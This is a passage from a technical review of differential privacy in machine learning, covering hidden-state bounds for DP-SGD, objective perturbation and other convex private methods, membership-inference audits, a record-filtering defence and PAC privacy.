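where σ is here the standard deviation of the noise added to the average gradient. On the plateau, n, b and C cancel and leave α(1 + ηβ)²D²/(η²σ²). Apart from constants, this is again no better than the last draw alone, and it does not improve with more data. Without the bounded set, their bound grows with every step. They also attacked models trained with diameters of 20, 60 and 100, and measured less leakage for smaller sets, which fits the theory.

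### Bounds without a bounded set

Kong and Ribero (2025) aimed for assumptions closer to real training code in *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*. Their batches follow a fixed cycle and need not be secret, and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. The loss must be smooth and weakly convex, meaning that adding (m/2)‖θ‖² for some m makes it convex. They also allow a convex penalty that need not be smooth. Chien and Li point out that, for a bounded set, Kong and Ribero's bound is slightly worse than the bound from the last draw alone.

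Their other bound needs no bounded set. After E passes over ℓ batches, the Rényi divergence is at most

4α (ηC/(bs))² × (1 + rE), where r = a^(2ℓ−2)/(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2ℓ−2)),

and a is the largest factor by which their analysis lets one step widen the gap. Composing over the passes gives 2αE(ηC/(bs))², so the new bound can be smaller only if r is below 1/2.

Ordinary DP-SGD clips gradients. With clipping, a² is at least 2 in their analysis, which keeps r above 1/2, so the bound is always worse than composition.

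If no gradient needs clipping, a approaches 1 as the loss gets closer to convex, and the gain can be large. With a² = 1.01 and 100 passes over 100 batches, r is about 0.016, and the bound is 19 times smaller than the composition bound. But this requires ηm to be about 0.005 and every possible record to have a gradient norm of at most C. These conditions are plausible for a nearly convex model, but developers usually cannot guarantee them for a deep network.

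### Training from loss values alone

*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) extends the bounded-set approach to zeroth-order optimization, which never computes gradients. This method shifts the model slightly in K random directions, measures how the loss changes, and updates the model accordingly. Other researchers have used it to fine-tune private language models with over 60 billion parameters, because it avoids storing a gradient for each example.

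Those earlier versions added noise only along the chosen directions. This works for composition, because a single step leaks information only along those directions. But differences from earlier steps can remain in other directions, where no noise masks them. Chien and colleagues therefore add a little noise in every direction and make the K directions perpendicular to one another. Using more directions then lowers the plateau, a benefit that does not appear in an analysis based on composition.

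The proof assumes that losses are smooth, gradients are bounded and the parameters are kept in a ball of radius R. For strongly convex losses, the privacy loss levels off after a number of steps proportional to βRn√d/(KΔ), where d is the number of parameters and Δ is the clipping threshold for loss differences. For a model with a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000, so the privacy loss may level off very late unless K is large. For non-convex losses, the bound has no closed formula and must be computed numerically. The paper plots it for 1,000 and 2,000 records. Chien and colleagues say that the method is not ready for fine-tuning language models.

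### Why the results do not conflict

Annamalai proved that hiding the intermediate models can be useless, whereas ε eventually stops growing under the conditions of the bounded-set theorems. Chien and Li explain that their theorem requires a gradient without jumps. It therefore doesn't apply to Annamalai's loss, whose gradient jumps wherever the rounding switches from one multiple of 10 to the next.

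The jumps are only part of the explanation. Cebere and colleagues note that they could smooth the jump in their landscape by rescaling it. A smoothed version changes very quickly near the ridge, so it has a large β, and the theorem allows the gap between two models to grow rapidly.

The bounded set matters more, because Annamalai's parameter needs a range about 1,000 wide to store evidence between −0.5 and 0.5 in its digits. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the last draw alone guarantees an ε of about 504,000 on such a range. The limit therefore exists even for this loss, but it is far above the audit's values of 1 to 10 and does not contradict them. A set small enough to make the plateau useful would be too small to hold the digits.

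### What is still unknown for ordinary networks

Most image classifiers and language models are trained with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Neither the theorems nor the counterexamples show how much hiding the intermediate models helps these networks.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Their gradients jump when a unit switches on, so the theorems that require continuous gradients do not apply. Smoother units avoid the jumps, but Chien and Li expect the constants for a whole network to be large and suggest analysing each layer separately. Standard DP-SGD also does not keep the parameters in a bounded set.

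However, nobody has made a standard network with cross-entropy loss store evidence the way Annamalai's loss does, and Annamalai leaves this case open. Part of the attack looks possible, because Feng and Tramèr, whom Cebere and colleagues cite, chose an architecture and starting weights that kept one record's gradients almost entirely on one parameter throughout training. But Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that the same record could also steer the other records' gradients, as happens in their artificial landscape.

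For a network that uses each record about once per pass, the true ε against someone who sees only the final model could therefore be well below the value from composition. A developer still cannot report a smaller number, because no proof supports one. Such a proof would need a property that limits how well training can preserve an early difference, and that real networks have but Annamalai's loss lacks. Researchers have not yet found such a property.

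## Can convex models and their own private methods replace DP-SGD?

For convex losses, researchers know how accurate any private method can be, up to constants and logarithms, and a version of DP-SGD already reaches that limit. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied convex losses with gradients of length at most 1 on a set of diameter 1. They proved that for every (ε, δ)-private algorithm there is a dataset of n records on which its average loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

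√d/(nε),

where d is the number of parameters. Noisy stochastic gradient descent comes within logarithmic factors of this bound.

Even linear losses are this hard. On a ball, the best model for a linear loss points in the direction of the average record, so training means estimating d averages. Hiding one record takes noise of order 1/(nε) in each average, and the d errors together have length of order √d/(nε). The bound applies even if only the final model is released and the intermediate models stay hidden.

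With a strongly convex loss, the error falls to the order of d/(mn²ε²), where m is the strong convexity constant. But a penalty added to make the loss strongly convex also moves the model away from the best one, which adds an error of order m. Choosing m to balance the two errors brings the total back to the order of √d/(nε).

Error on new data also includes sampling error, which affects non-private training too. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) showed that the best achievable error is then of order 1/√n + √d/(nε). The second term, which comes from privacy, is larger than the first, which comes from sampling, when d exceeds nε². Logistic regression on MNIST has 60,000 images (n) and 7,850 parameters (d), so at ε = 1 the sampling term is 0.0041 and the privacy term is 0.0015. With a million parameters, the privacy term would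 be 0.017.

These figures leave out constants, which matter in practice. For models and gradients of length at most 1, the explicit guarantee for noisy SGD in the 2019 paper is

10 × max(√(d ln(1/δ))/(nε), 1/√n),

or 0.069 for the MNIST example with δ = 1/n². That is 47 times the simple privacy term, though part of the gap may be unavoidable, because the lower bound omits constants too.

A specialized convex method can therefore improve on DP-SGD through better constants, less computation or special structure in the data, but not through a better general rate. The advantage in computation has shrunk. The 2014 algorithm took n² steps, or 3.6 billion for MNIST. Feldman, Koren and Talwar (2020), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reached the optimal rate for sufficiently smooth losses with a number of gradient evaluations proportional to n. For losses that are not smooth, Liu (2024),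 in *Advancing Differentially Private Optimization*, uses on the order of the smaller of n^(5/4)d^(1/8) and n^(3/2)/d^(1/8) gradient evaluations, which is about 3 million for MNIST, ignoring constants.

Special structure also helps DP-SGD. Watkins and Arora cite a 2021 result by Song and colleagues for generalized linear models without a bounded set, in which the rank of the feature matrix replaces d. The rank never exceeds the number of records, so a dataset of 5,000 documents, each with 100,000 word counts, behaves like a problem with at most 5,000 parameters. Song and colleagues proved this for noisy gradient descent, so the result is not a reason to switch to another method.

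### Adding noise to the answer or to the objective

In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009) developed two methods that add noise only once. One of them, output perturbation, trains the model as usual and then adds noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this approach for neural networks. For a strongly convex loss, the noise is easy to calibrate because replacing a record moves the minimizing parameters by at most 2L/(nm), where L bounds the gradients.

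In the earlier logistic regression, with n = 10,000, L = 1 and m = 0.02, this distance is 0.01. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each parameter gives ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Training can take any number of steps, since the guarantee depends only on the minimum.

Objective perturbation adds the noise before training. It draws one random vector z and minimises

F(w) + ⟨z, w⟩,

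where F is the average loss plus the penalty and ⟨z, w⟩ is the sum of the products of their coordinates. The added term tilts the loss surface in a random direction. The tilt moves the minimum far where the surface is flat and only slightly where it is steep.

Objective perturbation raises the loss less than output perturbation does. In the example, a z with standard deviation 0.0002 per coordinate moves the minimum by about 0.01 in a direction where only the penalty gives the loss curvature, but by only 0.001 where the curvature is 0.2. Output perturbation adds noise of 0.01 in both directions, so in the steeper one it raises the loss about 100 times as much as objective perturbation does. The privacy guarantee is only slightly weaker, with ε rising from 4.4 to about 4.6 under Watkins and Arora's bound for an exact minimum. Chaudhuri and colleagues also found objective perturbation generally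 more accurate in experiments on two real datasets.

DP-SGD can achieve the same effect by averaging its models. If a long full-batch run publishes every model and adds the noise that composition requires for ε = 4.4, then near the minimum, where the loss is roughly quadratic, the average of its models has noise of about 0.0002 divided by the curvature. This is about the same noise as with objective perturbation. Averaging is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Objective perturbation therefore doesn't have much less noise than well-run DP-SGD, though it may be easier to use.

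### Why the solver has to finish

The privacy proof for objective perturbation works backwards from the released model. At the exact minimum the total gradient is zero, so

z = −∇F(w).

For each dataset, only one noise vector could therefore have produced the released model w. Replacing Jane's record changes this vector by at most 2L/n, and Gaussian noise makes two vectors that close almost equally likely. The mapping from noise to model also stretches or squeezes the noise by an amount that depends on the dataset. In the example, this difference changes the likelihood ratio by at most 0.125%.

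Real solvers stop slightly short of the minimum, so the gradient is not quite zero and the equation no longer recovers the noise. The remaining error depends on the data and could in principle carry information about Jane's record, much as Annamalai's loss stored evidence in a parameter's digits.

In 2019, Iyengar and colleagues proposed a fix called Approximate Minima Perturbation (AMP). The solver runs until the norm of the gradient is below a tolerance τ. Strong convexity then guarantees that the model is within τ/m of the true minimum, and a second addition of Gaussian noise hides the remaining error. With τ = 10⁻⁶ in the example, this error is at most 0.00005, and extra noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 hides it while increasing ε only slightly.

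*Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (Redberg, Koskela and Wang, 2024) extends AMP to losses with unbounded gradients by clipping the gradients, which preserves convexity for generalized linear models. It also identifies a mistake that had gone unnoticed for a decade, which was to treat the gradient difference between two datasets as fixed. That difference depends on the released model, which in turn depends on the noise. Once the mistake is corrected, the privacy bound gets worse as the number of parameters grows, unless the model has the structure of a generalized linear model.

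Cortild and Cartis (2026), in *Quadratic Objective Perturbation*, add a random quadratic term to the loss as well as a random linear one, so gradients no longer have to be bounded everywhere. The records' gradients only need to differ by a limited amount at one publicly known point. The loss must still be convex and smooth, and an inexact solution again needs noise added to the output.

### One noise draw and a fixed number of steps

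Watkins and Arora showed in October 2026 that adding noise a second time is not always necessary. Their method draws z once, starts at w = 0, takes N ordinary gradient steps on the tilted loss and releases the last model, even though it is not the exact minimum.

They prove that after enough steps, different noise vectors lead to different final models, at least within a ball that contains the noise with near certainty. For a given dataset, each final model therefore again corresponds to one noise vector, and the classical argument applies with small corrections that shrink geometrically as N grows.

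The theorem covers generalized linear models with a quadratic penalty, and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. The feature vectors must have bounded length. The loss must be convex with bounded slope and curvature, and the curvature must not change too abruptly. The learning rate can be at most one over the smoothness constant. The starting point must be fixed and public, because a starting point proportional to z can make the noise cancel and expose the data.

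Once N is large enough, the bound on ε and δ doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Changing Jane's record can alter the gradient only along her old and new feature vectors, so only the noise in those two directions matters. The required number of steps still depends on the dimension d, but only inside a logarithm. The accuracy bound also depends on d, since the noise contributes up to dσ²/(2m), where σ here is the standard deviation of each coordinate of z.

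Their example is a logistic regression with a million records, 10,000 parameters and m = 0.01. The main theorem requires at least 1,319 steps, and 1,500 steps give ε = 1 with δ = 5.2 × 10⁻⁸. A more detailed version of the bound needs only 519 steps for a δ just under 10⁻⁷. With 99% probability over the sample, the expected excess loss is at most 0.059, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. Almost all of the 0.059 comes from the sampling bound, and the noise contributes about 0.0001.

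This result comes from a calculation, not from training a model, and it assumes 1,500 passes over the full dataset. As n grows, the method needs on the order of n^(3/2) ln n gradient evaluations in a typical setting, while AMP with a faster solver needs n ln n. The method is simpler, though, and has no output noise to calibrate.

### Measured accuracy on linear models

Redberg and colleagues compared AMP with two versions of DP-SGD on logistic regression. One version kept the best of ten learning rates without counting the search towards ε. The other chose the learning rate with a private selection method and counted the search. AMP can try different learning rates without increasing ε, because its guarantee holds for any solver that reaches the tolerance. The table gives test accuracy at δ = 10⁻⁵ on the Adult census dataset and an artificial dataset.

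| Dataset | ε | DP-SGD, tuning not counted | AMP | DP-SGD, tuning counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1 | 81.6% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| Adult | 1 | 83.5% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Adult | 8 | 84.2% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Artificial | 0.1 | 93.9% | 90.1% | 77.3% |
| Artificial | 1 | 95.3% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| Artificial | 8 | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.2% |

When tuning counts toward the privacy budget, AMP beats DP-SGD in every row, by a wide margin at ε = 0.1 but barely at ε = 8. It loses in every row if tuning is left out of the budget, so its advantage here comes from being tuned without using any privacy budget, not from adding less noise.

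The comparison probably overstates how much tuning must hurt DP-SGD. The learning rates tried for DP-SGD ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 0.1, so many of the trials were likely wasted, while AMP's ranged only from 0.08 to 0.5. A developer who knows a reasonable learning rate from similar public data would lose less. Redberg and colleagues also point out that they used RDP accounting for both methods, although tighter accounting exists for DP-SGD. On the other hand, they tuned only the learning rate, and a fuller search would have hurt DP-SGD more.

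### Turning a small network into a convex model

Linear models on raw pixels are much less accurate than neural networks, so a convex method is of limited use for images unless the model can be made richer. *Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy* (Romijnders and Koskela, 2024) does this by approximating a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units as a convex problem.

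Such a network is hard to train because each unit's weights determine both when it switches on and what it outputs. Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that, if the hidden layer is wide enough, one can replace the training problem with a convex one that lists every possible pattern of units being on or off across the dataset. There are too many patterns to list, so Romijnders and Koskela sample some at random.

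1. Draw P random vectors u₁, …, u_P before training and keep them fixed.
2. For each image x, make P copies. Keep copy i if x lies on the positive side of uᵢ, and otherwise set it to zero.
3. Join the copies into one long feature vector and train a linear classifier on it.

With 64 random vectors, MNIST's 784 pixels become 50,176 features, so a ten-class model has about 500,000 parameters. The switches never change during training, so the loss is convex, and a quadratic penalty makes it strongly convex. Bok and colleagues' hidden-state bound can then apply to training that uses batches in a fixed cycle, which is easier to implement than Poisson sampling.

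In their main experiments, Romijnders and Koskela assumed, but did not enforce, that the learning rate was small enough for this bound to hold. The table is from a further experiment in which they enforced this condition by rescaling the images. The values of ε are for replacing a record, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Training method and model | MNIST, ε = 1.33 | MNIST, ε = 4.76 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1.33 | CIFAR-10, ε = 4.76 |
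|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, ReLU network | 91.2% | 93.4% | 41.7% | 46.4% |
| DP-SGD, convex model | 92.5% | 94.5% | 41.5% | 45.3% |
| Cyclic batches with hidden-state bound, convex model | 91.0% | 93.2% | 41.7% | 45.0% |

The convex model roughly matches the small network. But the hidden-state bound doesn't improve its accuracy, since ordinary DP-SGD on the same convex model does better on MNIST and about equally well on CIFAR-10. The guarantee is also in doubt, as it is with Ye and Shokri's recipe, because clipping may not preserve convexity with ten classes.

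Matching a two-layer network is also a weak test on CIFAR-10. An ε of 4.76 for replacing a record corresponds to roughly 2.4 for adding or removing one, and the best private networks trained without other data reach 60% accuracy at an ε near 1. Those networks can learn features such as edges and textures from the images, which random switches on raw pixels cannot do.

### Better features or a convex loss?

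A linear classifier can still do well with good features. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2020) trained linear models on handcrafted image features, which are computed by a fixed formula rather than learned from data. At moderate values of ε, these models clearly outperformed the private deep networks of the time on several standard image tasks. Neither the linear models nor the deep networks used extra images, so the comparison is fair in its use of data.

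The models with handcrafted features did better even though they had more parameters to train, and therefore more noise in total. Tramèr and Boneh attribute this to faster training. Good features let even non-private models learn much faster at low learning rates, so a private model can reach a given accuracy before it uses up its privacy budget.

Liu gives another reason why extra parameters may do little harm. When a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model, most of the gradient lies in a few directions. Training with gradients restricted to those directions recovered the original performance, even though the noise still entered every direction. In simulations with 10,000 records and ε = 2, the loss hardly rose with the number of parameters when the gradients were concentrated in this way, but it did rise when they were spread evenly. The worst-case rate √d/(nε) is therefore a poor predictor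 of the loss for a model whose features put most of the useful information into a few directions.

The experiments let us separate the effect of features from that of convexity. When the features are fixed, the special convex methods barely change accuracy. AMP trails DP-SGD by less than one percentage point in five of the six comparisons when the privacy loss from tuning is not counted, and the hidden-state bound gives no gain on the convex image model. Better features improve even DP-SGD a great deal. Romijnders and Koskela found that their random switches significantly outperformed logistic regression on raw pixels, and *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) lists further gains from preprocessing and from features learned on public or synthetic data. Most of the accuracy gain thus comes from the features. Convexity mainly makes training easier to tune and its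 privacy guarantee easier to prove.

A convex model on fixed features also cannot adapt those features to the private data, while DP-SGD can train the whole network. Tramèr and Boneh estimated that deep networks needed about ten times as much private data to overtake their handcrafted features. The other way to beat those features was to learn better ones from public data in a similar domain. A hospital with unusual scans may find no such data, and features learned from its own patients would need privacy protection too. DP-SGD on the whole network may be the better choice if the hospital has enough scans, but a private linear classifier on fixed features is a strong alternative if it has few. DP-SGD can train that classifier as well.

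## How much can a realistic attacker learn, and can one rely on it?

Neither a convex loss nor a hidden training history gives an ordinary neural network a much smaller proven ε. But the attackers a hospital faces may be far weaker than the one the proof assumes. Researchers have measured how much such attackers can learn, and some have proposed new privacy definitions that assume an attacker with limited abilities.

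### Which limits can a trainer enforce?

An attacker can be weaker in four ways, and the trainer has control over only some of them.

| Power | What the DP-SGD proof allows | A weaker attacker | Can the trainer enforce the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Every intermediate model | The final weights, or only the model's answers | Yes, while checkpoints and weights stay secret |
| What it plants | Any gradient, at any step | An ordinary record | Yes for gradients, less so for records |
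| What it knows | All the other records | Some of them, or only what such data usually looks like | Rarely |
| What it can compute | Anything | A limited number of training runs | No |

Modi and colleagues point out that trainers can often impose the first two limits by computing all gradients themselves and publishing no checkpoints. Neither limit holds in federated learning, because participants also supply the gradients. Crowdsourced data may contain planted records.

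Giving people only a model's answers, rather than the model itself, protects less than it may seem to. Many attacks need only the model's loss on one record, and anyone can calculate that loss if the answers include probabilities.

The trainer can mostly only hope that the other two limits hold. A trainer can't make hospital staff forget who the patients were, and a published model stays available to later attackers, who will have cheaper computers and better methods.

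The starting weights also affect how much an attacker can learn. The DP-SGD guarantee holds even if the attacker chose them. A trainer can rule this out by drawing the weights at random and keeping them secret, but not when fine-tuning a downloaded model.

### Ordinary records and only the final model

In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) tested how much the starting weights help an attacker who plants one ordinary record and sees only the final model. They trained 100 small image classifiers on a set of images and 100 more on the same images plus a blank one, all from the same starting weights. The attack calculated each finished model's loss on the blank image and used it to guess whether the image had been in the training data.

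Earlier audits started from random weights. Annamalai and De Cristofaro instead pretrained the model without privacy on the half of the data they had set aside, and for CIFAR-10 they added a related image collection. A pretrained model already fits ordinary images well, so their gradients are small and the blank image's gradient stands out. On MNIST, five passes of pretraining lowered the average length of the clipped gradients from 1.00 to 0.51. The table gives the audited ε, averaged over five repetitions.

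| Data and starting weights | Proven ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 3.41 |
| MNIST, pretrained | 0.08 | 0.54 | 1.89 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 4.96 |

We can convert the CIFAR-10 results at a proven ε of 10 into detection rates, assuming δ = 10⁻⁵. An attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate then detects the blank image about 1.6% of the time when training starts from random weights, and 11% of the time when it starts from pretrained ones. The guarantee allows a detection rate of up to 37%.

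The gap was smaller on small datasets. With 1,000 images and a proven ε of 10, the audited values were 7.21 for MNIST and 6.95 for CIFAR-10. The gap nearly disappeared when Annamalai and De Cristofaro privately trained only the last layer of a large network pretrained on public images. They report an audited value of 9.33 in their detailed results but 8.30 in their introduction. Random starting weights for the last layer made little difference. So a private linear classifier on fixed features may get almost no extra protection from the attacker's limits.

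These figures are estimates, not strict lower bounds. With 100 models on each side, counting errors could support an ε of at most about 3.5, even if the attack made no mistakes. The higher values rely on the formula that treats the attack's scores as two bell curves, and Modi and colleagues prove that this can fail when the attacker sees only the final model. All the models also trained on full batches. Small random batches may hide a record better, and Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave open whether audits can come close to the proven ε when such batches are used.

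Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* and concluded that audits of DP-SGD with an ordinary record and only the final model are still far from tight. The only exception they found was logistic regression. They suggest first studying slightly stronger attackers, who either plant gradients but see only the final model or plant an ordinary record but see every model. If even those audits stay loose, a better theorem may be possible.

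### Removing the records that attackers can detect

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues proposed minimising the audited ε while keeping the proven one. Their method adds a filter to DP-SGD.

1. Train for one pass over the data.
2. Give each record a score for how unusual it is. The main score is the largest coordinate of its clipped gradient.
3. Permanently drop the five highest-scoring records in each class, then continue training.

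Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10. For a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes, it removes one record per class at a time, or 6.5% of the records in total.

Dropping records according to their contents doesn't raise ε. Suppose the scores are 9, 7, 4 and 2 without Jane's record, and her record scores 8. Dropping the two highest scores leaves 4 and 2 without her record, and 7, 4 and 2 with it. The remaining datasets still differ in one record, though it is no longer hers. Every later step is therefore still a DP-SGD step on neighbouring datasets, and composition gives the same total ε as if no records had been dropped.

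This works because each score depends only on the record itself and the current private model. If the scores depended on the average of all gradients, Jane's record could change every score, and the filtered datasets might differ in many records.

A careful developer would change two details of the published algorithm. It updates a record's score only when the record enters a batch, so the filter also depends on the secret batches, a case the theorem as stated does not cover. Rescoring every record before each filtering step would remove the doubt about whether the theorem applies. The algorithm also divides by qN, which should be a fixed public number for the reasons given earlier.

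The filter usually costs little accuracy. The table gives test accuracy without and with it.

| Data and model | Proven ε = 2 | ε = 6 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 97.4% → 96.6% | 98.5% → 97.7% | 98.6% → 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 32.8% → 32.9% | 66.9% → 65.6% | 71.2% → 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 52.5% → 53.2% | 66.6% → 67.1% | 71.4% → 70.7% |
| Shopping records | 74.5% → 73.2% | 86.9% → 86.9% | 87.7% → 83.1% |

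The 4.6-point loss on shopping records is an outlier. In the other 24 comparisons, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points.

For the audits, Modi and colleagues planted one record and trained 200 models with it and 200 without it. The attacker again saw only the final model. The next table gives the audited ε for the small networks without and with the filter, at a proven ε of 10.

| Planted record | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
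|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 3.71 → 0 | 0.46 → 0 |
| Image altered to fool the model | 3.03 → 0 | 1.14 → 0.07 |
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 → 0.69 | 0.47 → 0 |
| Image built from the pattern that varies least in the data | 3.46 → 0 | 2.93 → 0 |

### Real privacy or weak tests?

Some of this protection is probably real. Unusual records leak the most, and a record that the filter drops early has little influence on the final model. The noise added later then masks that influence.

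But the planted records are also conspicuous, so the audits may mostly measure how well the filter finds them. A less conspicuous record might stay in the data and still leak. Modi and colleagues tried to build one by repeatedly adjusting an image to lower its score. The filter still caught it, on average within the first 17 of 100 passes, and the audited ε fell from 1.96 to 0.

Attackers who could plant gradients did much better. In one attack, 500 planted gradients stayed just below the filter's threshold, and the audited ε was 27.26 with or without the filter. That ε measures the effect of all 500 together, so it doesn't contradict a proven ε of 10 for each. In another attack, two groups of planted gradients cancelled each other out until the filter removed one group and exposed the other, which raised the audited ε from 4.43 to 27.26. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce this second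 attack with ordinary records because they could not control the size of the gradients well enough.

The near-zero results also depend on the choice of score and on how often the filter runs. Six of the ten scores tested on CIFAR-10 left an audited ε above 1.1. Filtering every 5 to 20 passes, instead of every pass, left about 1.2 to 1.4. The measurements are also noisy: two experiments with a blank MNIST image and no filter gave audited ε values of 3.71 and 2.45.

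A stricter analysis makes the filter's benefit harder to see. If the auditor chooses the attack's threshold on separate models and counts errors without assuming normal distributions, the audited ε without the filter is 0 for the small CIFAR-10 network and at most 0.67 for MNIST. With 1,000 models instead of 400, the audited ε for MNIST is up to 1.16 without the filter and 0 with it, so the benefit is still visible in that case.

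Modi and colleagues do not present the audited ε as a guarantee. They say that either the filtered algorithm is much more private than theorists can prove, or auditors need stronger tests. They call the audited ε a "moving target" and hope that auditors and algorithm designers will keep challenging each other. If attacks keep failing, theorists may be able to prove why.

They also checked whether removing some records makes others easier to detect, as earlier researchers had found in training without privacy. They compared the losses of all the remaining MNIST records across 1,000 models and found no record that leaked as much as the blank image had. As they describe the experiment, however, the models differed only in whether their training data included the blank image. The test could therefore show whether another record's loss reveals that the blank image was in the training data, but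 not whether that record itself had become easier to detect.

The filter mainly disadvantages unusual people. On a version of MNIST in which colour marks a minority within each class, it removed every minority record when the minority was 0.5% of the class. When the minority was 5%, the filter removed 21% of minority records in one class and 28% in the other, and at 25% it removed only 3% to 4%. Without the filter, a planted minority record had an audited ε of 1.15 and a majority record 0.04, so the minority needs the protection more. But the filter protects minority records by removing them, so the model learns less about the people they describe. For patients with a rare disease, that may defeat the purpose of contributing their data.

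### Can failed attacks guide a decision?

A failed attack does not show that a stronger one would also fail. On CIFAR-10, with a proven ε of 10, Annamalai and De Cristofaro raised the audited ε from 0.69 to 4.96 by changing the model's starting weights. A developer who had taken the first figure as the true ε would have underestimated it by a factor of seven, and could not have recalled a model that was already public.

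Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, found the same problem in privacy defences that have no proof. They attacked five of them on CIFAR-10 and measured about ten times as much leakage as standard evaluations had suggested. Those evaluations often used attacks that were weak or not adapted to the defence. One defence, HAMP, hides how confident a model is. In a replication by Modi and colleagues, an attack that used only the predicted labels for shifted and flipped copies of an image still detected 28.5% of mislabelled members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

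Averaging an attack's success over all records is also misleading. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm whose only output is whether one particular person's record is in the data. That person has no privacy, but the algorithm looks almost perfectly private in an evaluation that averages over 50,000 records, because no attack's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than 0.002 percentage points. They therefore recommend measuring leakage on planted records that resemble the most vulnerable ones, as audits of DP-SGD already do.

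Their results also support the case for measurement. DP-SGD with so little noise that its proven ε was meaningless gave the best protection in their comparison, beating all five other defences at similar accuracy (at least 88%). A developer who looked only at ε would have dismissed it as offering no protection. A very large proven ε can mean that a run is easy to attack or only that it lacks a good proof, and it offers little help in choosing a method when every option that is accurate enough has one.

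Audits are most useful for choosing between methods with the same proven guarantee. The filter can be judged this way because a developer who adds it keeps the original ε, even if a later attack defeats the filter. Using a low audited ε to justify adding less noise is much riskier, since the protection then depends on nobody finding a better attack.

### Guarantees against an attacker who is unsure about the data

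Another approach is to assume in the privacy definition that the attacker has limited knowledge, then prove a guarantee under that assumption. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) limits what the attacker knows about the data but allows unlimited computing power. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.

In the definition, the data X comes from a distribution 𝒟, and the attacker knows 𝒟 and the algorithm M but not X. After seeing the output M(X), the attacker guesses something about X. A rule ρ determines which guesses count as successful. It might require the attacker to recover a record approximately, or to tell whether Jane's record was used. M is (δ, ρ, 𝒟)-PAC private if no attacker can succeed with probability 1 − δ or more. A larger δ therefore means more privacy, unlike in differential privacy.

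Some guesses succeed without any leak, so Xiao and Devadas also compare the attacker's best success rate before seeing the output, p, with the rate afterwards, r. One version of their bound is

r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ≤ I,

where I is the mutual information between the data and the output, a measure of how much the output reveals about the data on average. If the attacker starts with a 50% chance of guessing whether Jane's record was used, I = 0.02 keeps the chance below about 60%.

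The trainer can set the noise by simulation, without a proof about the algorithm's worst case.

1. Draw many datasets from 𝒟 and run the algorithm on each.
2. Measure how much the outputs vary, and in which directions.
3. Add Gaussian noise, with more of it where the outputs vary more.

If a single number has variance v across the simulated runs, adding noise with variance s² limits I to ½ ln(1 + v/s²). Keeping I at 0.02 therefore takes noise with a standard deviation about five times that of the number. An output that barely changes from one dataset to another needs very little noise, even if some contrived dataset would change it completely. If an output has many coordinates but varies in only a few directions, the total noise need not grow with the number of coordinates. The method also needs no gradient clipping, since it treats training as a black box.

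Unusual records can lose their protection. Suppose Jane's record would shift the released number by 100, but only one dataset in a million contains a record like hers, and nothing else affects the number. The number's variance is 0.01 and its standard deviation 0.1, so noise of 0.5 is enough to meet the guarantee. If Jane does turn up in the data, the number jumps by 100 and anyone who sees it can tell she is there. The guarantee still holds because it averages over datasets, and she is almost never in one. A simulation with a few thousand runs would probably never include her. Differential privacy would require noise in proportion to the shift of 100.

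A trainer can reduce this problem by creating the attacker's uncertainty instead of assuming it. In the membership version of PAC privacy, the attacker may know the whole pool of patients, but the trainer secretly uses a random half. If Jane is in the pool, she appears in half of the simulated datasets, so the standard deviation is 50 and the noise rises to about 250. This hides whether the computation used her record, but not that she belongs to the pool. However, each run uses only half the data, and one extreme record adds noise for everyone.

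Even then, the guarantee is an average over outputs. A limit of I = 0.02 would allow an algorithm to reveal with certainty whether it used Jane's record in 2.9% of runs, and reveal nothing in the rest. Differential privacy with δ = 10⁻⁵ rules this out. Hiding membership also doesn't stop a model from repeating what it memorised. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) found this with a planted text.

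Xiao and Devadas show that differential privacy implies PAC privacy under suitable assumptions about what the attacker already knows, but that the reverse is generally false. When PAC privacy needs less noise than DP-SGD, part of the reduction may come from a weaker guarantee, especially for people whose records are rare.

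## How does PATE turn private data into a public model?

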